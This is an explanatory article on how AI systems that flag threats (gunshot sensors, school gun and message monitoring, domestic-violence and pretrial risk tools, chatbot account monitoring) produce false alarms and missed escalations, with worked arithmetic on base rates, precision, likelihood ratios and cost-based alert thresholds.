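# False alarms and missed escalations when AI systems classify threats

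## The systems, the two kinds of error and how they are counted

Police forces, schools, crisis services and technology companies use AI systems to judge whether a sound, an image, a conversation or a case file points to danger. The judgement usually appears as an alert on someone's screen. In a school, for example, software may search security camera footage for guns. When it marks an object in a student's hand, a reviewer, perhaps in another country, gets a still image and a few seconds of video. The reviewer can call the school and the police, or dismiss the clip and wait. Calling when the object is a phone sends armed officers towards a student who has done nothing wrong, while waiting when it is a gun loses time when someone could have locked the doors.

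A false alarm is an alert about a situation that was not dangerous and would not have become dangerous. A missed escalation is a situation that turned dangerous without an alert, or after somebody rated it too low to act on. Calling the police about the phone is a false alarm, and dismissing the gun is a missed escalation.

### What goes in, what comes out, who responds

Gunshot sensors are microphones spread across a neighbourhood. A bang reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and software uses those differences to work out where it came from (Mares, 2022, *Gunshot Detection*). An algorithm then sorts gunfire from fireworks and backfiring engines. In ShotSpotter, which is used in more than 180 cities, a vendor employee also checks the recording before an alert goes to the emergency call centre or a patrol officer's phone. The whole process takes less than 60 seconds, according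 to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*.

Camera-based gun detection uses a building's existing cameras. The vendor Omnilert describes software that scans video for shapes and context consistent with someone brandishing a firearm, then sends a snapshot to a person, who may work for the vendor or the school. Education Week (2025) reported that at VOLT, another vendor, trained staff watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment and decide whether to alert school officials or the authorities.

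Other systems work on text. Gaggle, a US company, monitors the email, documents and chats that students produce on school accounts. According to its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, software flags an item, one employee checks it, and a second grades its urgency. Gaggle emails the school, or phones if the threat looks immediate. It calls the police when a child's life appears to be in danger and three attempts to reach the school have failed. Chatbot companies also monitor their own users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated tools flag ChatGPT accounts and conversations, and how trained staff then dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, a step known as a referral.

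In Spain, police enter what they know about a domestic abuse case into VioGén, which returns a risk level for a new assault. Each level carries its own protection measures, and officers reassess the case periodically, according to the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*. Suicide risk models take in health records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier attempts, and return a probability or risk tier that helps a clinician decide whom to contact. Software for emergency call handlers takes in the call and returns a transcript, a summary or a prompt about urgency, and the handler decides what help to send. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried automated transcription of calls and then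 stopped. They warn that accuracy can depend heavily on a caller's accent and whether the caller is crying.

### Detection and prediction

A camera that flags a gun performs detection, and an officer who arrives soon enough can check whether the gun was there. VioGén predicts whether a dispute will turn violent, and suicide risk models predict whether a patient will attempt suicide. Nobody can check these predictions when they are made, because the events have not happened yet. Monitoring of chats and school accounts involves both detection and prediction. A message can announce an attack already under way, but OpenAI points out that a message may also look harmless alone and worrying as part of a long conversation.

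The distinction matters for testing because a system can be excellent at detection and useless as a warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, using a failure that is more clearly defined than human violence. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, sometimes fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they hit a length limit. The researchers marked where each loop began and compared monitors by when they first raised an alarm. One monitor was a deliberately crude rule that fired only when a response reached the limit. Because every looping response reaches the limit, this rule was almost perfect on the usual ranking score, which measures how reliably a monitor places bad cases above good ones, but its alarm came too late to prevent the loop. Trained monitors with near-identical ranking scores also differed widely in how much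 they flagged just before a loop. Similarly, a classifier that recognises a fight only once punches land could do very well on an archive of video clips and give no notice of the next fight.

### Why "escalating" is harder to label than "present"

Developers train and test these systems on past cases that people have labelled. A person can label a picture "gun" or "no gun" by looking at it, but to label a dispute "escalating", they have to know what happened afterwards and decide how long to wait and what counts as escalation.

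Those choices can change the figures severalfold. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a study of the tools US courts use to assess defendants awaiting trial, puts the share re-arrested for a violent felony at 2% to 5% in most jurisdictions, and the share re-arrested on any charge at 20% to 30%. Both labels also rely on arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on what people do.

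Timing is even harder to judge. In the language model study, human reviewers upheld 97% to 99% of the automated judgements that a response had gone into a loop, but they kept the marked starting point in only 74% to 92% of those cases. People are unlikely to agree more often on when a quarrel became dangerous than on when a text began to repeat itself.

Responding to a flag can also make a correct flag look like a false alarm. Suppose a risk tool flags 100 households, and 40 of them would have seen violence if nobody had stepped in. Officers visit all 100 and prevent violence in 30 of the 40, so the records show violence in only 10 households. Anyone scoring the tool from those records will conclude that 10% of its flags were correct, when 40% were. If the visits had prevented nothing, the tool would have scored 40%.

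*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) gives the formal version. Let Y(0) be the outcome of a case if nobody intervenes and Y(1) the outcome if somebody does. Let f be 1 when the system raises an alert that triggers the intervention, and 0 when it does not. The outcome that enters the records is

Y = Y(0) × (1 − f) + Y(1) × f

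Whether the alarm was right depends on Y(0). For every flagged case, the records contain only Y(1).

Jorgensen and colleagues note that police data usually leave out what officers did, so a case that a good intervention kept quiet looks like one that was always low risk. A model trained on such data can underestimate risk, as hospital models have. In an example from *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), asthma appeared to lower patients' risk because hospitals had been treating asthma patients intensively. A doctor who trusted the low score and sent such patients home would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them safe. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, add that models paired with the most effective treatments may show the lowest accuracy after launch. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*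 similarly finds that a model that separates cases less well after deployment may have helped.

A vendor still cannot justify counting every case in which no harm occurred as a success. Gaggle credits its alerts with helping to save 1,408 students who were planning or attempting suicide in the 2020–21 school year. That number depends on what would have happened without the alerts, which the records cannot show. A comparison could, and Balcarcel and colleagues suggest giving the model to some hospitals or units at random and withholding it from others.

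### The four outcomes in a million cases

If every case can be labelled correctly, each has one of four outcomes. For example, a hypothetical system might assess 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are real threats, and flag 95% of the real threats and 1% of the harmless cases.

| | Real threats | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 true alerts | 9,999 false alarms | 10,094 |
| No alert | 5 missed escalations | 989,901 correctly left alone | 989,906 |
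| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats, here 0.01%. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the system flags, 95 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 9,999 out of 999,900. Precision is the share of alerts that are real: 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the counting:

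precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

After an alert from this system, a real threat is about 94 times as likely as it was before, but the alert is still almost certainly false because harmless cases far outnumber real threats. On a test set in which half the cases are real threats, the same system has a precision of 99%. A vendor could honestly report that figure, but a school with very few guns would learn almost nothing from it.

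People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. In the example, the false positive rate is 1%, while about 99% of alerts are false. A third figure, the share of all cases that lead to an alert, is also easy to misread. Gaggle reports that about 0.0036% of the items it analyses become incidents that an adult needs to know about. That would be about 360,000 incidents among the roughly 10 billion items it says it handled in a school year, but the percentage doesn't show how many were real. In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis that Fortune (2025) published.

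### Moving the threshold

Most of these systems produce a score and send an alert when it reaches a threshold. The Conversation's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* compares the threshold to a setting on a control knob. Lowering it catches more threats but raises more false alarms. The middle row below repeats the million-case example, and the rates in the other rows are invented to show this trade-off.

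| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Missed escalations | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 95.00% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.00% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 30 | about 1,000 | 6.5% | 99.90% |
| No alerts at all | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | none | 99.99% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 25 more threats and adds about 360 false alarms for each one. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches four more and adds about 10,000 false alarms for each. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio, which is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed escalation.

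Catching more events does not always bring such a steep rise in false alarms. In a test on financial data, *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) reports a model that caught 11.5% of rare episodes in advance with 0.61 false alerts per security per year. It caught 24.1% with 1.03 and 42.5% with 1.64, so the share caught rose by roughly the same amount for each extra false alert. The target rates were 0.5, 1 and 2 false alerts, which the model only roughly matched because a threshold chosen on one set of data does not keep exactly the same false alarm rate on the next.

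A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of danger only if the system's scores are calibrated, so that about 95% of the cases scored 0.95 turn out to be real threats. Calibration makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it does not make the system better at telling threats from harmless cases.

### What "accuracy" hides

Accuracy is the share of all cases, dangerous and harmless, that the system classifies correctly. In the table, accuracy rises as the system catches fewer threats and peaks when it raises no alarms. De Negri and colleagues saw the same effect in their language model data. Only a few percent of responses failed, so a monitor that never raised an alarm was highly accurate.

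Vendors sometimes calculate accuracy and false positive rates in other ways. SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy for ShotSpotter and a false positive rate below 0.5%. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, confirmed both figures and explained that they count only errors that customers report and the company accepts. An alert that sends officers to an empty street therefore counts as correct unless the customer reports it as an error. Edgeworth checked whether customers who seldom report errors were making the result look better, and found that they changed it by less than one percentage point. But that check compares customers with one another, so it cannot reveal errors that nearly all of them leave unreported.

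The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* used officers' findings to assess ShotSpotter alerts. Police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. Precision was therefore between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was real. The police department plausibly argues that some were real, but it does not track whether later evidence confirms them. Mares notes that the true error rate of gunshot detection is hard to establish in the field.

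The city's contract with the vendor used another measure, which divided the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus the shootings that the system missed or wrongly dismissed. This resembles sensitivity, but it counts every alert as a success, even the false ones. In Manhattan in February 2022, there were 105 alerts and 30 missed or wrongly dismissed shootings, for a score of 78%. If a fifth of those alerts were real, which was the highest confirmed share in any month the auditors sampled, sensitivity would have been 21 out of 51, or about 41%.

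## How unequal costs determine where the threshold should be

A reviewer who sees a 20% chance that a student is holding a gun believes the object is probably harmless. Calling the police can still be the right decision if missing a gun is much worse than sending officers to look at a phone.

### The rule for a calibrated score

Let p be the probability that a case is a real threat, C_FN the cost of a missed escalation and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Assume for now that acting on a real threat prevents all the harm and that correct decisions cost nothing. A reviewer who waits then faces an expected cost of p × C_FN, the cost of a miss multiplied by its probability. A reviewer who acts faces an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Acting is better when

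p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

The two sides are equal when p reaches

threshold = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2 (50%). If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/3 (about 33%), and if a miss is ten times as bad, it is 1/11 (about 9%). The reviewer with a 20% suspicion should therefore wait if a miss is twice as bad and call if it is ten times as bad.

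Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that only the relative costs of the two errors matter, so doubling both costs leaves the threshold unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose the cost ratio, but can do so without putting a price on a life.

The cost ratio can also be calculated from the threshold. In *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court*, Berk, Bleich and colleagues (2018) give the example of forecasting that a defendant will be arrested again, where a threshold of 0.75 implies that a false alarm is considered three times as bad as a miss. According to *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many physicians would treat a suspected blood clot in the lung at a probability of only 5% to 10% if an allergy ruled out the definitive test. On the simple rule, this implies that they consider one untreated clot as bad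 as 9 to 19 unnecessary treatments.

Cost-sensitive classification in machine learning means choosing the action with the lowest expected cost instead of the most likely label. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains the logic with the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Developers sometimes try to build the cost ratio into training by removing harmless examples from the data. Elkan worked out how many to remove, but argued that removing them has little effect on several standard methods. He recommended training on the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards. The scikit-learn software library now includes a tool that tunes a threshold to stated gains and costs.

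When scores are not calibrated, counts of past errors can be used instead. In the hypothetical million-case system above, the high threshold catches 70 threats and raises about 1,000 false alarms, or about 14 for each threat caught. This threshold is better than no alerts only if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving to the middle threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 360 times as bad, and moving to the low one only if it is more than about 10,000 times as bad.

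### Signal detection theory

The rule is older than machine learning. Engineers developed signal detection theory for radar, and psychologists then applied it to perception and memory. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains that the theory separates how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence the observer demands before saying yes. A percentage of correct answers mixes the two together.

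He imagines two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces but also claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but claims to recognise 50% of the new ones. The first gets 84% of all answers right and the second only 74%, yet under the theory's standard assumptions their memories are equally good, and the scores differ because the second person says yes on weaker evidence.

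The theory also gives the best place for that criterion. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. David Green and John Swets made it part of their 1966 textbook on the theory. It covers all four outcomes, with B_TP as the benefit of a correct alert and B_TN as the benefit of correctly leaving a harmless case alone:

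criterion = [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [(B_TN + C_FP) / (B_TP + C_FN)]

The criterion is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common evidence of that strength is among real threats than among harmless cases. It depends on the base rate because raw evidence, unlike a calibrated probability, does not already account for how common threats are. With a base rate of 1%, a cost ratio of 10:1 and no separate benefits, the criterion is 99 × 1/10, or 9.9. Evidence of exactly that strength raises the probability of a threat from 1% to 9.1%, which is the threshold from the simple rule. With a base rate of 10%, the criterion falls to 0.9. An agency that moves a system from a setting with a 10% base rate to one with a 1% base rate must therefore require evidence 11 times as strong, even though its cost ratio has not changed.

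Assigning a value to each of the four outcomes makes it easy to count the same harm twice. Suppose a missed attack is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who counts the lives lost as a harm of missing the attack, and the same lives saved as a benefit of catching it, doubles the ratio to 20:1. Elkan found a similar mistake in the costs published with a well-known bank loan dataset. He recommends measuring every outcome from one baseline, such as the situation before the decision.

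Some harm may remain even when a threat is caught. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a cost of 95 to an undetected disease, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 15 to a detected and treated disease. The last cost isn't zero because patients can still die and treatment has its own cost. Treatment therefore reduces the cost of disease by 80, which puts the threshold at 5/85, or 5.9%, rather than the 5% it would be if treatment removed the whole cost.

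When one kind of error is worse than the other, a less accurate criterion can be the better choice. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, simulated a task in which correct answers earned 10 points, false alarms lost 15 and misses lost 1. The most accurate criterion got 84% of answers right and earned an average of 7.1 points per decision. A stricter criterion got 82% right but earned 7.5.

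When a system separates threats from harmless cases poorly, no threshold keeps both false alarms and missed threats low. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, measured separation as the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. With equal numbers in each group and equal costs, a distance of 1 gives error rates of about 30%, and a distance of 2 gives about 15%. Error rates near 5% require a distance of more than 3, which published diagnostic tests rarely reach. If an airport whose screening system has a distance of 1 wanted to send no more than 1% of riskier passengers through its quicker checks, it would have to deny those checks to about 90% of low-risk passengers.

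Scurich and colleagues also learned that US airport security selects passengers for quicker checks partly at random, rather than by a fixed cut-off. Passengers whose scores suggest lower risk have better odds, but the randomness is meant to keep attackers from relying on any score. If nobody adapted to the system, the randomness would only add errors. It may be worth having because attackers do adapt, which the simple rule does not account for.

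### When a response prevents only part of the harm

The derivation so far assumes that acting on a real threat always works. Let e be the share of the harm that the response prevents. Acting on a real threat then still leaves a cost of (1 − e) × C_FN, so acting is better only when

p × e × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and the threshold becomes

threshold = C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN)

At a cost ratio of 10:1, the threshold is 0.091 if the response prevents all the harm. If it prevents 30%, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If it prevents 10%, the threshold is 0.50, the same as when the two errors are equally bad and the response prevents all the harm. If it prevents nothing, the threshold is 1, and no uncertain case justifies risking a false alarm.

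For this to work, p has to be the probability of harm if nobody intervenes. *The threshold model revisited* warns that the classic medical rule counts outcomes twice when doctors define a disease by the outcomes that treatment is meant to affect. Predictions of violence carry the same risk, because the police hope to prevent the event that the system predicts. A model trained on households that officers had already visited gives a p that those visits have somewhat lowered. Multiplying that p by e counts the effect of intervening twice.

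### Watching, checking and calling back

An agency usually has options between sending armed officers and doing nothing. Swets and colleagues note that a graded set of actions may need two or three thresholds. Suppose that a needless phone call does a tenth as much harm as a needless police visit, and that a missed escalation does as much harm as ten needless visits. Suppose also that a call prevents 10% of the harm in a real case and a visit prevents 30%.

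If a needless visit costs 1 unit, a call costs 0.1 in a harmless case and saves 1 in a real one, so it becomes worthwhile when the probability of a real threat reaches 0.1/1.1, or 9%. A visit is worthwhile only if it improves on the call. It adds 0.9 to the cost in a harmless case and saves another 2 in a real one, so its threshold is 0.9/2.9, or 31%. Comparing the visit with doing nothing would put the threshold at 25%, and the agency would sometimes send officers when a call would be better.

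Checking is different because it changes p. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer described two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats immediately above the upper one, and orders a test in between. Both thresholds depend on how good the test is. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, the test's likelihood ratios determine the distance between them.

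Suppose missing a real threat is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and responding to a real threat prevents the harm. Without further checks, the agency should act when the probability of a real threat is above 9.1%. Now suppose it also has a free, instant check that confirms 90% of real threats and wrongly confirms 10% of harmless cases. The agency should then ignore cases below about 1.1%, check those between 1.1% and 47%, and act at once on the rest. Checking cases outside that range is pointless because neither result would change what the agency does. The range is narrower if the check costs money or takes time.

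Another reason to withhold a verdict is that similar models can disagree about the same person. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models of the same type on slightly different samples of COMPAS, a set of data on US defendants and later arrests. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test, the models split almost evenly, so the label depended on which model was used. Cooper and colleagues propose that a system abstain in such cases. A person close to the threshold may be there because of the training sample, and a further check is easier to defend than a forced yes or no.

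### The argument for a very low threshold

People often argue that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, so the threshold should be very low. The rule appears to support them: at a cost ratio of 1,000:1, it gives a threshold of 0.1%. But the argument also needs five premises that usually go unstated:

1. The cost ratio is the same for every case.
2. Harm to people wrongly flagged and harm to victims belong on one scale.
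3. The response prevents the harm.
4. The response does no harm of its own.
5. False alarms do not make later threats easier to miss.

The costs of errors vary between cases. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $5,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. The costs of misclassifying threats vary at least as much. A school monitor may flag a planned shooting, a fight and a joke. Someone who sets the ratio of miss costs to false-alarm costs with the shooting in mind, then applies it to all three, greatly overestimates the cost of missing a fight. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity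 Models?*, note that missing ransomware may cost several orders of magnitude more than handling a false alarm, but for a detector of port scans, in which someone probes a network for openings, a false alarm may cost as much as a miss or more.

The second premise is moral, and the hardest to test. The formula adds up costs without regard to who bears them, so a hundred police visits to one innocent family count the same as one visit to each of a hundred families. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, discusses pretrial detention, where wrongful detention harms the defendant and wrongful release puts other people at risk. He says that needless detention arguably violates a right as well as reducing someone's welfare, and that many people object to trading rights against each other as if they were costs. He also finds it plausible that detaining someone who would have been re-arrested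 violates their rights, in which case some correct alerts would be wrongs too. Someone who accepts these objections can still think a missed attack is terrible, but can no longer calculate the threshold by dividing costs.

How well the response works can matter as much as how bad the attack is. If a response prevents only 1% of the harm, a cost ratio of 1,000:1 is equivalent to 10:1 with a perfect response, so the threshold rises from 0.1% to 9.1%. People who make the argument tend to describe the attack in detail and assume the response will work.

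Responses can also do damage. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with suspected lung cancer, where they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Both diseases kill, but chemotherapy does much more harm to a patient who doesn't need it. A police visit might also make a real case worse, for instance by provoking a violent partner. Suppose a missed case does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, and a visit prevents 30% of that harm. If visits do no damage in real cases, the threshold is 0.25. If a visit to a real case does as much damage as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 0.33. If it does three times as much, the damage cancels everything the visit prevents, so a visit isn't justified at any probability.

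Rare disasters caused by false alarms also limit the ratio of harm from a missed attack to harm from the average false alarm. If one false alarm in 500 led to a death as bad as the missed attack, the ratio could not exceed 500:1, however trivial the other 499 were.

The last premise matters even to someone who gives false alarms no weight. Marwah and colleagues note that frequent false alarms can lead operators to dismiss every alarm. In the million-case example, the low threshold flags only four more threats than the middle one. If its extra false alarms led staff to overlook 5% of the threats it flagged, they would act on 94 threats, compared with the 95 flagged at the middle threshold.

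The argument is therefore strongest for mild responses. When the alert only prompts someone to look at a video clip again, a false alarm takes up a few seconds, so a very low threshold makes sense if the reviewer can keep up. The argument is weakest when the alert sends armed officers, because that response can injure people and its benefit is often unknown.

### Thresholds as moral judgements

Long argues that decision thresholds are "value-laden". Data can help estimate the probability that a person is dangerous, but how high that probability must be to justify action depends on how bad each error is, which no amount of data can settle. He thinks fairness depends on thresholds that give each person's interests their proper weight, and he argues mainly against the view that it requires equal false positive rates across groups. Different thresholds for two groups may be justified if detention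 harms one more than the other.

On this view, poor calibration can be a moral fault. Long imagines a risk score of 8 that means an 80% chance of re-arrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants. A judge who detains everyone scoring 8 or more applies the same cut-off to both groups. But by the simple rule, the judge is in effect treating a wrongful detention as four times as bad as a wrongful release when the defendant is white, and only one and a half times as bad when the defendant is black.

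A developer who leaves the software at its default threshold to avoid such judgements still adopts a cost ratio. Berk and colleagues describe 0.50 as a widespread default, and anyone who uses it with calibrated probabilities treats the two errors as equally costly. Elkan notes that standard learning methods also use 0.50 implicitly, because they aim to maximise the number of correct answers. Few people who worry about missed attacks, or about armed police at the wrong door, would defend a 1:1 ratio.

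Other technical choices also obscure the cost ratio, in less obvious ways. An agency can set an acceptable rate for one error and accept whatever rate of the other follows. Scurich and colleagues note that this avoids explicit consideration of the relative costs, but the agency has still accepted a trade-off between the two errors. Developers often choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity but does not account for the cost ratio. On five cybersecurity datasets, Marwah and colleagues cut the cost of errors by an average of 49% by choosing thresholds with a stated ratio instead. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that health care decision makers are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio behind their decisions, or are unaware of it.

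A ratio worked out from a threshold is weak evidence of what somebody believes. A threshold of 0.25 fits both an agency that thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm and expects to prevent all of the harm, and one that thinks a miss is ten times as bad and expects to prevent 30% of it. A third agency might choose 0.95 without weighing misses against false alarms, because it believes people have a right to be left alone unless the evidence is nearly certain. Long, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, accepts that assigning numbers to such a view would only restate conclusions already drawn from the moral theory. To judge a threshold, an outsider therefore needs to know the agency's reasons for it and its estimate of how well the response works.

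## Why most alarms about rare violence are false

How probable a threat must be before an agency should act depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed threat. Whether a flag can raise the probability that far depends on how rare the threat is and on the flag's likelihood ratio (its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate).

### The likelihood ratio bound

Pollanen calculates how high the likelihood ratio must be for a flag to reach a given precision, and calls the result the "Likelihood Ratio Wall". The proof needs only Bayes' theorem. Let π be the base rate, s the sensitivity and q the false positive rate. Flagged real threats then make up a share s × π of all cases, and flagged harmless cases a share q × (1 − π). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a flagged case is real:

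precision / (1 − precision) = (s / q) × π / (1 − π)

A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a threat by its likelihood ratio. For precision to reach a target α, the odds must reach α / (1 − α), so

likelihood ratio ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

The bound applies to any yes-or-no flag, whether it comes from a points table, a neural network or a judge. At a base rate of 3%, the odds before the flag are 3 to 97, so a flag that is right half the time needs a likelihood ratio of 97/3, or about 32. These are some of the values Pollanen gives:

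| Target precision | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 3% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 33 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19 | 32.3 | 99 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 297 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 891 |

Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of the tools that US courts use before trial at about 2 to 6. With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, precision is 11%, so a court would have to detain about nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence, even if detention always worked.

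Validation studies often omit precision and report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen violent defendant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one. The AUC does not depend on the base rate. In Pollanen's illustration, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70% when half the defendants are violent and about 10% when 3% are.

### Where the range of 2 to 6 comes from

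Pollanen calculates only one likelihood ratio from individual records, using 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were scored by the COMPAS risk tool. The tool flagged as high-risk 39.6% of those who were later re-arrested for violence and 9.2% of the rest, a ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). The data defined violence broadly, so the base rate was 17.3%, and 47% of the flags were correct (the tool's precision). Pollanen then applies the same ratio to a 3% base rate and gets a precision of 12%, which assumes that the flag would distinguish people equally well under a narrower definition of violence.

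The rest of the range is inferred from published AUCs, including a median of 0.68 across 19 instruments. Tools with the same AUC can have different likelihood ratios, because a stricter cut-off usually raises the ratio. Pollanen agrees but argues that a cut-off that raised it enough would miss most violent defendants. This argument holds up, because if the scores of violent and non-violent defendants followed bell curves of equal width, a tool with an AUC of 0.66 could reach a likelihood ratio of 32 only by catching fewer than one violent defendant in ten million.

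Two studies from New Mexico checked this more directly by testing the violence flag of the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool, on people whom courts had released. In 10,872 felony cases, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, found new violent offences among 12.7% of flagged defendants and 4.7% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. In *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, which covered 22,387 cases, the figures were 8.7% and 4.0%, for a ratio of about 1.9. These ratios put the flag at the very bottom of the range. Severson and colleagues still recommend the assessment as an aid to judges, but want judges to receive more information about its uncertainty on violence.

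Studies of released defendants may understate the base rate, because judges may have detained the most dangerous people. A higher base rate would lower the required ratio. Pollanen considers this the strongest objection and replies that doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would still leave a required ratio of about 16. That is a good reply for a tool whose alarms have to be right half the time. Pollanen also argues, from a simplified model, that heavy policing lowers the precision a tool can reach for the people being policed.

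### Why recalibrating the scores cannot help

Suppose a tool gives a group of defendants a score of 60%, but only 12% of them become violent. The developer can recalibrate the tool so that they score 12%. The new score matches the observed rate, but the flag doesn't distinguish violent people from harmless ones any better than before.

To prove this, Pollanen takes any rescaling f that keeps higher scores higher. The people who scored at least t before are exactly those who score at least f(t) afterwards, so flagging them gives the same sensitivity, the same false positive rate and the same ratio between the two. An agency that keeps its old numerical threshold will flag a different group, but it could have flagged that group by moving the threshold on the old scores. Rescaling men's and women's scores separately can change how people rank, but only because it adds information about sex.

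### The same problem in psychology and computer security

Psychologists had this argument about their own tests decades earlier. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) held that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than base rates alone. They complained that researchers "virtually never" reported base rates, so nobody could tell whether most tests met this standard. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also saw colleagues mistake a test's sensitivity for its precision.

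The Broward County flag would fail Meehl and Rosen's test at a 3% base rate. A court that believed the flag would be right about 89% of the time, but it would be right 97% of the time if it assumed nobody would be violent. Compared with that assumption, believing a flag corrects an error if the threat is real and creates one if it isn't, so it increases the number of correct decisions only when more than half the flags are correct. The test therefore requires precision above 50%, and it treats false alarms and missed threats as equally bad.

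Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the arithmetic to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If the software caught all 20 and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the software caught all 20.

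### When a flag that is usually wrong is worth acting on

A flag can be wrong most of the time and still justify a response. If a missed threat does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and the response always prevents the violence, responding is justified when more than 9.1% of flags are correct. At a 3% base rate, a flag reaches that precision with a likelihood ratio of only about 3.2, well within Pollanen's range. The violence flag in the two New Mexico districts, at 12.7%, would meet the threshold, while the Bernalillo County flag, at 8.7%, would fall just short.

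For a cost ratio of R to 1, the required likelihood ratio is (1 − π) / (π × R):

| Cost ratio | Required probability | Base rate 3% | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 32 | 999 | 99,999 |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | 3.2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100:1 | 1.0% | below 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000:1 | 0.1% | below 1 | about 1 | 100 |

If the value is below 1, the threat is probable enough to act on before anyone runs the software, so the agency should respond to every case.

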